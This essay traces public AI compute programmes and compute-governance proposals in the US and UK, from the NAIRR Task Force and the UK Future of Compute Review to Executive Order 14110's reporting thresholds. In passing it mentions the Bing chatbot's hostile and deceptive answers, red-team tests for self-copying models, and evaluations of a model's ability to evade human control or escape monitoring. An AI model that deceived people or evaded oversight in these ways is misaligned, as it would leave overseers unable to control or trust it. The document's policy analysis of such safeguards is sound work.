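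Despite these problems, the proxy can still serve the purpose GovAI gave it, because a tier only determines which proposals a person reads closely. If the threshold is low, a proxy that is wrong by a factor of ten can do this tolerably well, though it would be a poor basis for banning or approving a model.

### Other conditions, and what the Task Force took up

Several other responses to the OSTP and NSF request proposed conditions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues wanted the NAIRR to develop "compute accounting", a standard method for counting the operations each project uses. They compared it to the rules for company accounts. Larger users would have to document more, and the operators would regularly audit the largest. The NAIRR could then offer its method to industry. The proposal takes up the 2020 report's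 call for exact measurement, but it links access with oversight for a different reason, to test oversight tools on a public computer before asking companies to use them.

Like GovAI, Stanford's Ho, King and colleagues (2022) proposed a basic allowance by default, with an ethics impact statement from anyone who wanted more, in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report*. They were mostly concerned about workload, since reviewing every request would be onerous and early projects offer little to review. They also wanted a way to handle complaints afterwards. An impact statement records what researchers expect their work to do, so testing the finished model, which GovAI also wanted, is the better safeguard if large models have abilities their makers did not expect.

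Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, proposed attaching conditions to the models and datasets themselves. Its *Comments on U.S. National AI Research Resource Interim Report* asked for standard documentation, monitoring for high potential for misuse, and licences that would let the NAIRR take action against people who misused its resources. The full letter also suggested restricting access to material created with intent to harm. This approach suits downloadable models better than controlling access through an interface, but a licence deters only people whom a court can reach.

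The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted outright limits on harmful applications such as emotion recognition. An emotion-recognition project might need very little compute, so it could be approved under GovAI's lowest tier with only a project description and a signature. A list of forbidden applications, however, would not cover a general model with no particular application. The NAIRR could have used both kinds of rule, since they cover different risks.

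The NAIRR Task Force adopted parts of these proposals, mostly those that helped it ration computing or protect data. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reported that the Task Force wanted the NAIRR's operators to draw on NIST's risk framework and publish criteria for ethics review. The table compares the main requests with the Task Force's final plan.

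| Request | Final plan |
|---|---|
| GovAI: a platform for studying companies' models | Firms could contribute models in return for access, but the plan did not require or budget for this |
| GovAI: risk review that tightens with compute | Scientific review tightened with compute; the ethics criteria did not |
| GovAI: NIST's framework as a duty for the largest projects | Guidance for the operators |
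| GovAI: controlled release of risky models | Open release once work was reasonably mature, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data |
| Anthropic: 100,000 GPUs, 30 per cent of them for industry-scale projects | At most about 40,000 A100s; an option to give about half of the first machines' time to projects the size of GPT-3 |
| Sheehan, Critch and colleagues: compute accounting, with audits of the largest users | Consolidated records of each user's computing; the draft bill allowed audits for safety but did not tie them to size |
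| Stanford: a basic allowance, with ethics statements above it | A simple startup request; ethics criteria that did not depend on size |

At least four of the roughly two dozen responses had asked for closer scrutiny of larger allocations, so the Task Force knew of the idea, but it stayed close to what Congress had asked for. GovAI's researchers continued to make the case elsewhere. In 2023, *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, proposed that the British government adopt tiered access.

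### Subsidised access as a compute policy

By 2024 the two agendas shared a framework. Sastry and colleagues described three things governments can do with control over compute: see who is developing AI, enforce rules, and influence who gets computing power and for what. They called the third "allocation" and gave the NAIRR and other government supercomputers as its standard examples. On this view, governments steer AI by deciding where hardware goes, both when they grant machine time to a university and when they ban chip exports.

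Sastry and colleagues welcomed broad programmes for academics and non-profits, partly because they could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies. They thought a more targeted programme might do more good, and drew on differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. For example, a government could subsidise AI systems for cyberdefence, or require developers who used subsidised compute for mainly defensive technology to publish the results. Openness would then depend on whether a technology helps defenders more than attackers, whereas the Task Force's rule favoured openness for nearly everything.

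They considered the matter urgent because the computing needed for any given AI ability was falling, so amounts too small for any government to sensibly monitor would be able to do more and more. One response is to use the large machines that governments control to work on defences before that happens. This gives public computing a safety purpose that does not depend on academics checking companies.

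Sastry and colleagues also kept, at least in principle, the condition that GovAI had proposed in 2022. They expected the overwhelming majority of academics and non-profits to work on public goods, but thought subsidised compute must remain subject to oversight because poorly supervised grants in other fields had paid for unjustifiably risky research.

They also noted that many economists prefer giving people cash to giving them goods. Conditions on use are a reason to provide computing instead, because the operator of a public computer can see how much computing a project uses and can stop the project, while a funder who gives cash can do neither.

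Some measures in the same paper would disadvantage academics. To slow AI down, a government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers produce each year. Sastry and colleagues warned that this would probably raise the price of compute and most hurt people who already struggle to afford it. They also considered a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them gradually. This would probably raise prices too, but the reserve could rent its unreleased chips to less risky AI projects, which would include much academic research.

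## The UK Future of Compute Review and its critics, 2022–2023

On 13 June 2022, while the NAIRR Task Force was still working on its final plan, Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched a review of the advanced computing the UK would need over the next decade. Some of the researchers who had urged the Task Force to attach safety conditions to its machines made the same case to the British reviewers. The result disappointed them, and they published a reply.

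Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google, led the review. The other panel members were Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, Shaheen Sayed of the consultancy Accenture, Graham Spittle of Edinburgh University and Anne Trefethen of Oxford University. Their report, the UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), came out on 6 March 2023 with ten recommendations.

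The panel had to work out what computing British researchers, companies and public bodies needed, both for AI and for other work such as weather forecasts and simulations of jet engines, and which investments would be good value. The call for evidence, in the summer of 2022, put twelve questions to the public. Most were about users, supply and cost, but one was about the risks the spread of compute would bring and how to reduce them.

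### What the panel found

According to the panel, Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's computing capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the 25 fastest. Its most powerful public system, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th, and Frontier, the American leader, was 56 times as powerful. In 2005 only the United States had been clearly ahead of Britain. techUK's *To unleash Britain's potential in science and technology* put the British share of large-scale computing at 2.0 per cent in 2019, so the long decline had continued in recent years.

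The 1.3 per cent is a poor measure of capacity for AI research, though. It comes from the Top500, which ranks supercomputers by their speed on a standard test of high-precision arithmetic. Owners choose whether to enter, and the big cloud companies enter few of their machines. AI work also uses much lower precision, at which accelerators run far faster. The panel gave figures for Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, of 175 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) on the standard test and 10,000 petaflops of "AI performance".

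The number of accelerators was a more relevant measure. Public facilities offered British researchers fewer than 1,000 A100s, and the panel listed where they were. The table shows these numbers alongside what the facilities' directors reported about demand.

| System | Accelerators | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Tursa, run by the DiRAC facility | 456 A100s | DiRAC as a whole was 120 per cent oversubscribed |
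| Wilkes3, part of Cambridge's CSD3 | 320 A100s | CSD3 had no free time for the next six months |
| Baskerville | 208 A100s | 82 per cent busy on average in 2022, with a peak of 96 per cent |
| JADE | 504 V100s, an older chip | 80 per cent of academic time in use, its target |

The A100s add up to 984, and even that overstates what AI researchers had, because DiRAC exists mainly for theoretical science. Upgrades under way would add 346 more by 2025. The panel noted that a system more than 80 per cent busy is close to full in practice, because queued jobs rarely fit every part of the machine at once.

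In 2020 researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind used neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation for small molecules, with a grant of 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German supercomputer. The panel judged that the work would have been impossible in Britain. Even with the chips Britain had by 2023, it would have needed all of Tursa, the largest cluster in the table, for 78 days, which is more than a facility with a queue can give one project.

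The people who gave evidence complained even more often about a lack of skills. Many would-be users did not know how to find a suitable machine, apply for time on it or write software for it. Research software engineers, who do much of this work for others, were leaving universities because of low pay and short contracts. These complaints fit what CSET's survey had found in the United States. In response, the panel asked the government to pay for training and technical staff whenever it bought hardware.

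### Where the number 3,000 came from

Three of the ten recommendations dealt with planning. They called for a ten-year national strategy in 2023 and a roadmap by spring 2024, a new coordinating body, and help for small firms and other newcomers. Four dealt with computing infrastructure, including better cloud access and greener data centres. The last three covered skills, security and international partnerships.

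The most expensive request was for an exascale supercomputer, one that can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test. The panel wanted 250 petaflops immediately and the full machine by 2026. It cited two machines as a guide to cost: Frontier, priced at $600 million, and Jupiter, planned for Germany with a budget of €500 million. The exascale computer would serve all the sciences and include accelerators so that AI researchers could use it too.

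For AI, the panel asked for the AI Research Resource, with at least 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators, by the summer of 2023. The government could rent from cloud companies at first, because buying and installing a large system takes too long. Any AI researcher in the UK would get an allowance for small experiments, as in the Canadian system that Stanford had also taken as a model. Larger projects would compete in frequent calls open to any British organisation, including companies. The NAIRR Task Force had been much more cautious about commercial users.

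The panel chose the figure of 3,000 by judgement, considering how few accelerators British academics had, what other countries were buying, and the needs of a growing research community that also wanted to train large models. It did not publish a formula, but it named BLOOM and GLM-130B as models that the resource should be able to surpass. Researchers had trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay, using 384 A100s for four months. Chinese academics and a start-up had trained GLM-130B on 768 A100s for just over two months.

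Each of the two runs used roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 3,000 A100s supplies about 26 million GPU-hours a year, so it could repeat either run in about 16 days. If half its time went to projects of that size, it could complete eleven or twelve a year. The other half would give about 3,300 people 1,000 hours each on four GPUs, the amount the NAIRR Task Force had in mind for a typical user.

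If the aim was to keep up with other countries' public research, 3,000 accelerators was a sensible minimum. The US Task Force's budget would have bought up to 40,000 A100s over six years, in three equal rounds, for a country with five times as many people. Per person, Britain's 3,000 was slightly more than the first American round.

But the panel also wanted British researchers to work at the frontier of AI, and 3,000 chips were far too few for that. BLOOM and GLM-130B were roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Meta was already using seven times as many A100s, and Anthropic had suggested 33 times as many chips for the American public sector. At a third of their rated speed, 3,000 A100s would take ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If "top-spec" meant the newer H100, which is about three times as fast, the run would still take more than three years.

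The panel justified the spending mainly by economic growth. It cited estimates that £466 million of earlier spending on research computing would bring £3 billion to £9.1 billion in benefits, and that the Met Office's £1.2 billion weather supercomputer would repay its cost nine times over. These estimates are weak evidence for the AI Research Resource because they came from analyses that supported particular investments, and most of the machines were for other sciences. For the closest comparison, Nvidia's Cambridge-1 supercomputer for health research, the panel gave a cost of $100 million, benefits of $825 million and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 12.1, but dividing the benefits by the cost gives about 8.

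The panel also argued, on political grounds, that without enough computing Britain could not steer the development of frontier AI according to its own values. As an example of gaining influence over AI by building it, the panel described the Alan Turing Institute's plan for a British large language model that the public sector could trust.

### What two groups had asked for

Two groups of AI governance researchers submitted evidence to the review in 2022, both using its name as their title. They agreed that academics needed more computing power, but thought the government could also influence AI by tracking who used large amounts of compute.

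Heim and Anderljung (2022) began *Future of Compute Review*, their 5 August piece for GovAI, by asking whether academics would be better off with money than with public computing, a question that supporters of public computing often skip. Researchers with cash can decide whether to spend it on staff, data or chips. But university purchasing rules can make computing hard to buy, and a national fund could negotiate lower prices than any single laboratory. Heim and Anderljung did not settle the question but asked the panel to look into it.

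If the panel did recommend a public resource, they wanted the tiered and structured access that GovAI had proposed to the Americans five weeks earlier. They also suggested new uses for the interface to models. It could host systems that public bodies use, such as software for spotting suspected tax fraud, so that outsiders could test them. Researchers or officials might also get similar access to social media companies' recommendation algorithms and test experimentally whether these increase polarisation.

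Heim and Anderljung also extended the idea of tiers beyond users of a public computer to AI developers in general. They expected developers' legal duties to increase with the capabilities of their systems over the coming decades, and thought compute could become an important way to decide who had which duties.

Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) made that wider system a main request in *Future of compute review*. Jess Whittlestone worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy institute that studies extreme risks, and Shahar Avin at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their co-authors included Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic.

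*Future of compute review* recommended that the government give academics more compute, especially for safety, security and socially beneficial uses of AI, because whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests shape the technology. It also recommended that the government monitor how AI developers across the country use compute, with closer oversight of larger amounts. This monitoring would have included companies that paid for their own compute, unlike GovAI's tiers, which would have covered only people who received subsidised compute.

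### The reply

Whittlestone and Avin, together with Heim, Anderljung and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, answered the review in a four-page response subtitled "A Missed Opportunity to Lead in Compute Governance". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk presented it as a joint response by four organisations, including OpenAI. But GovAI published it with a note that the views were the authors' own and not GovAI's, so it is uncertain how far the other organisations endorsed the details.

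Whittlestone and colleagues welcomed the AI Research Resource, which several of them had supported in their evidence. But they objected that the panel had not considered how to ensure people used compute responsibly, particularly in developing frontier models. They repeated GovAI's warning that large models can surprise their developers, sometimes in harmful ways. They were writing a few months after the release of ChatGPT and just after Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had alarmed users with hostile and deceptive answers.

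They asked the government to explore four measures:

- Tiered access: people who wanted larger amounts of compute from the AI Research Resource would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or let outsiders review their systems.
- Reporting: AI companies would tell the government about training runs above a very high threshold, and might later need a licence for them. A voluntary pilot with willing companies could come first.
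- Customer checks: companies that rent out very large amounts of compute for AI would have to know who their customers were, as banks must in order to prevent money laundering and tax evasion. They might check names against a blacklist, or investigate whether a customer was likely to use the compute to violate human rights.
- Access to companies' models: the AI Research Resource would offer academics an interface to frontier models as well as machine time.

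They supported the fourth measure with GovAI's earlier argument that academics can scrutinise leading models without building their own. This argument is convincing given the panel's figures, since 3,000 accelerators could not have reproduced a frontier model.

The signatories stressed that the rules would be narrow. Weather forecasting and engineering simulations run largely on different hardware, and most AI research uses far too little compute to be affected. They expected customer checks to affect only a handful of clients. They argued that controlling the worst risks would let the government move faster everywhere else.

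Tiered access and an interface to companies' models would both be part of the public computer's terms of use. Reporting and customer checks would apply to private clusters many times its size, whether or not the government bought chips for academics. Only the public computer combined access and oversight on the same machine, which was easy because a body that allocates computing time can attach conditions to it.

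The signatories blurred this difference when they wrote that their kind of governance need only touch large, general-purpose models at leading companies. That describes reporting and customer checks, but tiered access would also apply to academics and start-ups, including teams whose models were several years behind the leading ones. The burden would still have been small. With 3,000 A100s, the AI Research Resource could run at most about 23 BLOOM-sized projects a year, so a few reviewers could have handled the strictest tier.

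### How fair the criticism was

The critics were right on the main point. The panel's long report devoted only one paragraph to the oversight of AI research. The panel wrote that this research was increasingly dual-use, meaning it could be used for harm as well as good, and that the government "may wish to consider" how to oversee its ethics and safety. It added that the government could also use its computing investments to support existing plans for AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy.

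The ten recommendations included none of this. The recommendation to set up the AI Research Resource covers the number of chips, datasets and staff, but not the terms of use. The security recommendation is about protecting computers and data from intruders, which would not stop an approved user from training a harmful model. The panel had asked the public about risks and received at least two detailed answers. One included a ready-made scheme for the panel's proposed computer, which the panel chose to leave out.

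But the critics overlooked parts of the text that supported them. The panel wrote that public AI systems should provide a platform on which companies could share their models securely with selected users through structured access. This is close to the critics' fourth measure and uses GovAI's term for it, yet they presented their proposal as an addition to the review without mentioning that sentence. A stronger complaint would have been that the panel accepted the idea in its discussion and then dropped it from the recommendations.

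The panel also said that the government might fund research into technical ways of monitoring and verifying how much compute people use to train and run advanced AI systems. The critics quoted the paragraph containing this suggestion but did not discuss it, although their own reporting rule depends on such verification. Without it, a company could hide a training run by leaving it out of its report. Brundage and colleagues had worried about this problem in 2020, and four of the five signatories returned to it in 2024 as co-authors with Sastry and colleagues. In this one respect, the panel's brief remark in March 2023 was more practical than the critics' reply.

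Elsewhere the panel noted that academics who depend on industry for computing lose some of their independence, with consequences for "oversight and safety". It therefore accepted that wider access could improve the scrutiny of AI, but it hardly considered that the people given access might need scrutiny themselves. It noted that many public computers require users to publish their results, but treated this only as a deterrent to companies with trade secrets, although the requirement would also apply to a team with a dangerous model.

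The panel had good reasons to leave out reporting requirements and customer checks. Its job was to assess the country's computing needs, and legal duties for companies belonged in the government's forthcoming white paper on AI regulation, which the panel mentioned. It would also have been awkward for a panel led by a Google vice president to write rules for firms that train large models and rent out computers, since Google does both. These reasons do not excuse the panel for saying nothing about tiered access, which concerned the rules for a computer that the panel itself was requesting.

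The critics also said little about how much Britain could achieve on its own. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud, mostly in American data centres, and customer checks in Britain would seldom have caught such runs. A duty to report would have reached further if it applied to developers with offices in Britain, especially DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The critics answered that Britain could lead by example. That was a reasonable hope, but the benefits of acting first would then depend on whether other governments followed.

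### £900 million and a white paper

In the Budget on 15 March 2023, nine days after the review came out, the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised around £900 million for the exascale supercomputer it had recommended, because AI "needs computing horsepower", as Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* reported. The money was also to pay for the AI Research Resource. A week later, in answer to a parliamentary question, the minister George Freeman said the money was subject to the approval of a business case, with the first investments due that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023).

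Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, had campaigned for a national supercomputer after an earlier government body stopped planning for one in 2010. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, he criticised the Budget for not explaining whether AI would get a system of its own. The government might only have meant that an exascale machine full of GPUs would suit AI better than the country's existing computers.

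A rough calculation suggests that the money could have bought both. At Frontier's price, an exascale computer would have cost about £500 million at the exchange rate of the time, and 3,000 H100s at $34,000 each would have added about £85 million. The remaining money, a little over £300 million, would have run them for just under three years if annual operating costs were 20 per cent of the purchase price, the upper limit that the NAIRR Task Force had used. The review's minimum for AI was therefore cheap compared with the exascale project, and the government could have afforded more AI chips.

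The government missed the panel's timetable. Researchers got access to the AI Research Resource in early 2025 instead of summer 2023, according to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response. The government published its *UK Compute Roadmap* more than a year after the panel's deadline of spring 2024.

The Budget included nothing on the conditions of use, and on regulation it went in the other direction. SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023), a summary for technology lawyers, notes that the government accepted all the recommendations on digital technologies from a separate review of "pro-innovation" regulation. They included a sandbox in which companies try out new products under the supervision of several regulators at once.

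The UK Government did not address oversight until 29 March, when it published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The white paper proposed a central team to identify and monitor AI risks, including unlikely but catastrophic ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. It recognised that only a small number of organisations were developing foundation models, which is a large part of the case for compute governance. But it proposed no new legal duties for them, on the grounds that it was too early to assign liability and that putting too much responsibility on them would hold back innovation.

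Within a month of the review, the government asked in its consultation on the white paper whether measuring compute could help to govern foundation models. The review panel had limited the idea to one paragraph, and the government made no proposal of its own. The UKRI TAS Hub, a publicly funded research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems, agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool.

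CLTR used the consultation to propose a more modest version of the reporting rule. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, sent to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later in 2023, recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading AI companies would share information about their compute use and about tests of what their models could do. Including tests improved on the reply, because compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

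In early 2024 the government accepted that the most advanced AI systems would eventually need binding requirements. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson, in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, welcomed this but thought ministers were moving too slowly. In a January 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords was still asking for "binding legislation with clear mandates, not advisory powers", and complained that voluntary approaches were failing (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026).

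## The US executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It placed new legal duties on developers of foundation models, which the British government had declined to do seven months earlier. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can draw only on powers and money that Congress has already provided. The 36-page order covered subjects as varied as visas and tenant screening. Section 4.2 required companies to report very large training runs, as Whittlestone and colleagues had urged the British government to do, and section 5.2 started a pilot of the NAIRR. Both had a 90-day deadline, which fell on 28 January 2024.

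### Reports on the largest models and machines

The Commerce Department was responsible for Section 4.2 and passed the main part to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had issued the 2022 rule on chip exports. The section covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

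A developer cannot know before training whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore set numerical thresholds to apply until Commerce replaced them.

| What had to be reported | Threshold | Who reported |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | The developer |
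| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | Whoever acquired, built or possessed it |
| A foreign customer's training run on an American cloud | More than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster like the one above | The cloud provider |

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could copy itself. Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

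A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could train a model at the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. This assumes the cluster runs at 35 per cent of its rated speed, which is realistic for a long training run.

The rules for cloud companies were narrower than the customer checks that Whittlestone and colleagues had proposed, because they covered only foreign customers. They extended to foreign firms that resell American cloud services, which would also have to report large training runs and verify their customers' identities from records such as names, addresses and means of payment.

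Biden relied on two laws. He required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. He based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, as he told Congress in a message printed in *House Document 118-75*. President Obama had declared the emergency in 2015 in response to foreign hacking. Biden also built on an order about foreign cloud customers that Donald Trump had signed on 19 January 2021.

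Because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, BIS had to justify its questions about AI safety as questions about military supply. When it proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024, BIS argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would need dual-use models, so the government had to know whether the models were safe and reliable (Federal Register, 2024). It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. Military supply is an indirect reason to ask chatbot companies about biological weapons, although the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

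BIS had already sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to the companies it identified as developing such models. Under the proposed rule, anyone planning a reportable run or cluster in the next six months would email BIS each quarter, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The rule also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second, dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, and left biological models to a separate survey.

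The Commerce Department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and to require about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. The 10²⁶ threshold was higher than the compute used to train any, or virtually any, model in use in 2024. Section 4.2 therefore required little work to comply with and mostly concerned models that did not yet exist.

### The NAIRR pilot

Section 5.2 of the order gave the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) 90 days to launch a pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force". Other federal agencies had 45 days to tell NSF what computers, data and software they could contribute, and NSF was also to seek private contributions. The section provided no money. It invoked no special law and did not need one, since NSF could already fund computing for researchers and the pilot would not compel anyone to do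 anything.

Neither section referred to the other. Section 5.2's nearest reference to safety was a requirement that agencies describe the "benefits and risks" of including each resource in the pilot. Biden told NSF to follow the Task Force, which had not adopted GovAI's proposal of stricter risk review for larger allocations, so the order left out that proposal too.

Section 4.2 did not exempt academics. Its duty to report clusters applied to any organisation, and BIS's proposed definition of a company could include universities and research centres. A NAIRR machine above the threshold would have been reportable, so the order's reporting rules and its NAIRR provisions stayed separate only because public machines were too small.

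The order's computing pilot and its reporting requirement could have complemented each other. Academics had asked for public computing partly to check companies' claims, and section 4.2 would have had companies regularly report the results of their safety tests. But the Defense Production Act required BIS to keep that information confidential, so researchers using the pilot could not have seen the results they might have tried to reproduce.

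Section 5.3 came closer to a conflict, because it directed agencies to address the "concentrated control of key inputs" to AI. BIS could do its work with a few thousand hours of paperwork because so few companies had enough compute. The conflict would have been mild, though, since BIS would have had perhaps 30 companies to deal with if competition policy had doubled the number of frontier developers.

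### A public machine against the thresholds

The size of the gap can be worked out from the most that the Task Force's plan allowed one provider to spend on equipment, $90 million. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- The whole sum goes on H100s at $34,000 each, the release price that Epoch AI gives. That buys about 2,650 chips.
- Each chip has a rated speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- One project has the entire machine for 90 days.
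- The chips sustain 35 per cent of their rated speed.

The machine's theoretical maximum is then about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 1/38 of the cluster threshold. The 90-day run uses about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1/14 of the training threshold. The first and third assumptions are generous, because a real provider would also have to buy servers, networks and storage, and serve other users. If half the money went on chips, the run would reach only 1/28 of the training threshold.

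The table changes the number of chips and keeps everything else the same.

| Machine | H100s | Share of the cluster threshold | 90-day run as a share of the training threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single award in the Task Force's plan | 2,650 | 3 per cent | 7 per cent |
| All six years of the plan's purchases, about $1 billion, on one site | 29,000 | 29 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Anthropic's suggestion for the American public sector | 100,000 | 100 per cent | 270 per cent |

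Under the plan as written, no public machine would have come near either threshold. A public machine on the scale Anthropic suggested in 2022 would have met both, and NSF would have sent BIS the same reports as a frontier company. The access and oversight agendas did not overlap because the government had decided to spend less on access.

Chips run faster at lower precision, and the order did not specify how precise an operation had to be, so the count is somewhat arbitrary. Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that halving the length of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 usually doubled the speed of older chips and makes Nvidia's newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. Counted in 8-bit operations, the $90 million machine would reach a nineteenth of the cluster threshold without being any more useful.

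The biological threshold is an exception because it is a thousand times lower. The $90 million machine would pass it in about 30 hours. A single team could pass it in a month with 110 H100s, well within what a strong proposal might win on a national machine. Academics do work at this scale. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences that the non-profit Arc Institute and its university partners announced in February 2025, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 20 times the threshold, on about 2,000 H100s.

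It is less clear whether such a team would have had to report. The definition of a dual-use foundation model required "broad data" and tens of billions of parameters, and many biological models have neither. But the interim threshold applied to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences. BIS never settled the question, because it had left biological models to the separate survey. Biology was still the one field in which an ordinary academic project on a public machine could have come under section 4.2, and section 5.2 gave NSF no instructions about it.

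Downloaded models raised a similar question. The order applied to any model "trained using" more than 10²⁶ operations, which could be read to include a model that a university had adapted after a company trained it above the threshold. BIS's proposed rule covered anyone "conducting" a training run of that size, so the university would have counted only its own operations. A separate provision of the order addressed the risks of adapting downloadable models by having Commerce consult the public and report to the president.

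### How long the gap would last

Better chips would have brought public machines towards the thresholds only slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, a new $90 million machine would not be able to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days until about 2033. Better algorithms would not have changed that date, because the thresholds are set in operations, however efficiently they are used.

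The abilities that the threshold stood for were becoming cheaper much faster. To estimate how fast, Anson Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They modelled a system's capability, C, as

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same while b rises that much, F must fall by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

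The public machine's 90-day run would use 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-fourteenth of the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, by the spring of 2025 the same run could train a model as able as one that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. That is about 18 months later, well within the machine's six-year life. The project would still not have to report the run, because it would remain below the threshold.

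The 18-month figure is very uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because estimates of k differ among the three Llama families. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold yearly fall, which would close the gap in under a year, but they distrust that result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, which would close the gap in about two years and five months. Almost any rate in the range would close it long before falling chip prices would.

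Small projects probably gain less than this. Anson Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale, and said they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses evidence that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A project using the whole $90 million machine would be near the upper end of that example, while a typical NAIRR user, with 1,000 hours on four GPUs, would be near the lower end.

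Academics would also need to know the improved methods, and companies keep many of theirs secret. Working them out takes experiments, which the operation count of the final run does not include. At the rate that You reports for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute would pay for the $90 million machine in less than a day. The machine could have trained a model that matched the frontier models of 2023, but its users would still have been far behind the frontier of 2025.

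The more serious problem was that Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models if Biden's order had remained in force with its interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic published data about its training runs that developers usually keep private, to help them agree on when to slow down. Most of the models were below the threshold, some of them far below, and a post on LessWrong by backslashN notes that the company's count includes the later stages of training.

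Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models took more than 10²⁶ operations, in which case the threshold would still have covered the models that mattered most. The requirement to report clusters would have remained more effective than the one to report models, because companies have kept building larger clusters. Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic took over, would be over twice the cluster threshold if each of its GPUs performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. BIS would still have known who had the hardware, but it would have learned much less about the models they trained on it.

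According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's alternative to using compute is to judge a finished model by its capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much it contributes to developing new AI systems. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. A public computer could support some of that research, but counting its operations would be a poor way to tell whether it had trained a dangerous model.

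### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Subsection 2(ggg) of the new order lists the rescission, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

The reporting duties had not become permanent by then. BIS had stopped taking comments on its proposed rule in October 2024 but had not issued a final version, so the January 2024 survey was the main result of section 4.2. BIS had also proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 and left it unfinished. Trump's 2021 order on such customers stayed in force. Both laws that Biden had used also stayed in force, so a later president could restore the reporting requirements without going to Congress.

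The NAIRR pilot, which NSF had opened in January 2024, continued after the order was revoked because it depended more on budgets and donated computing than on the president's instruction. Compulsory reporting ended because it required an order directing BIS to use its powers.

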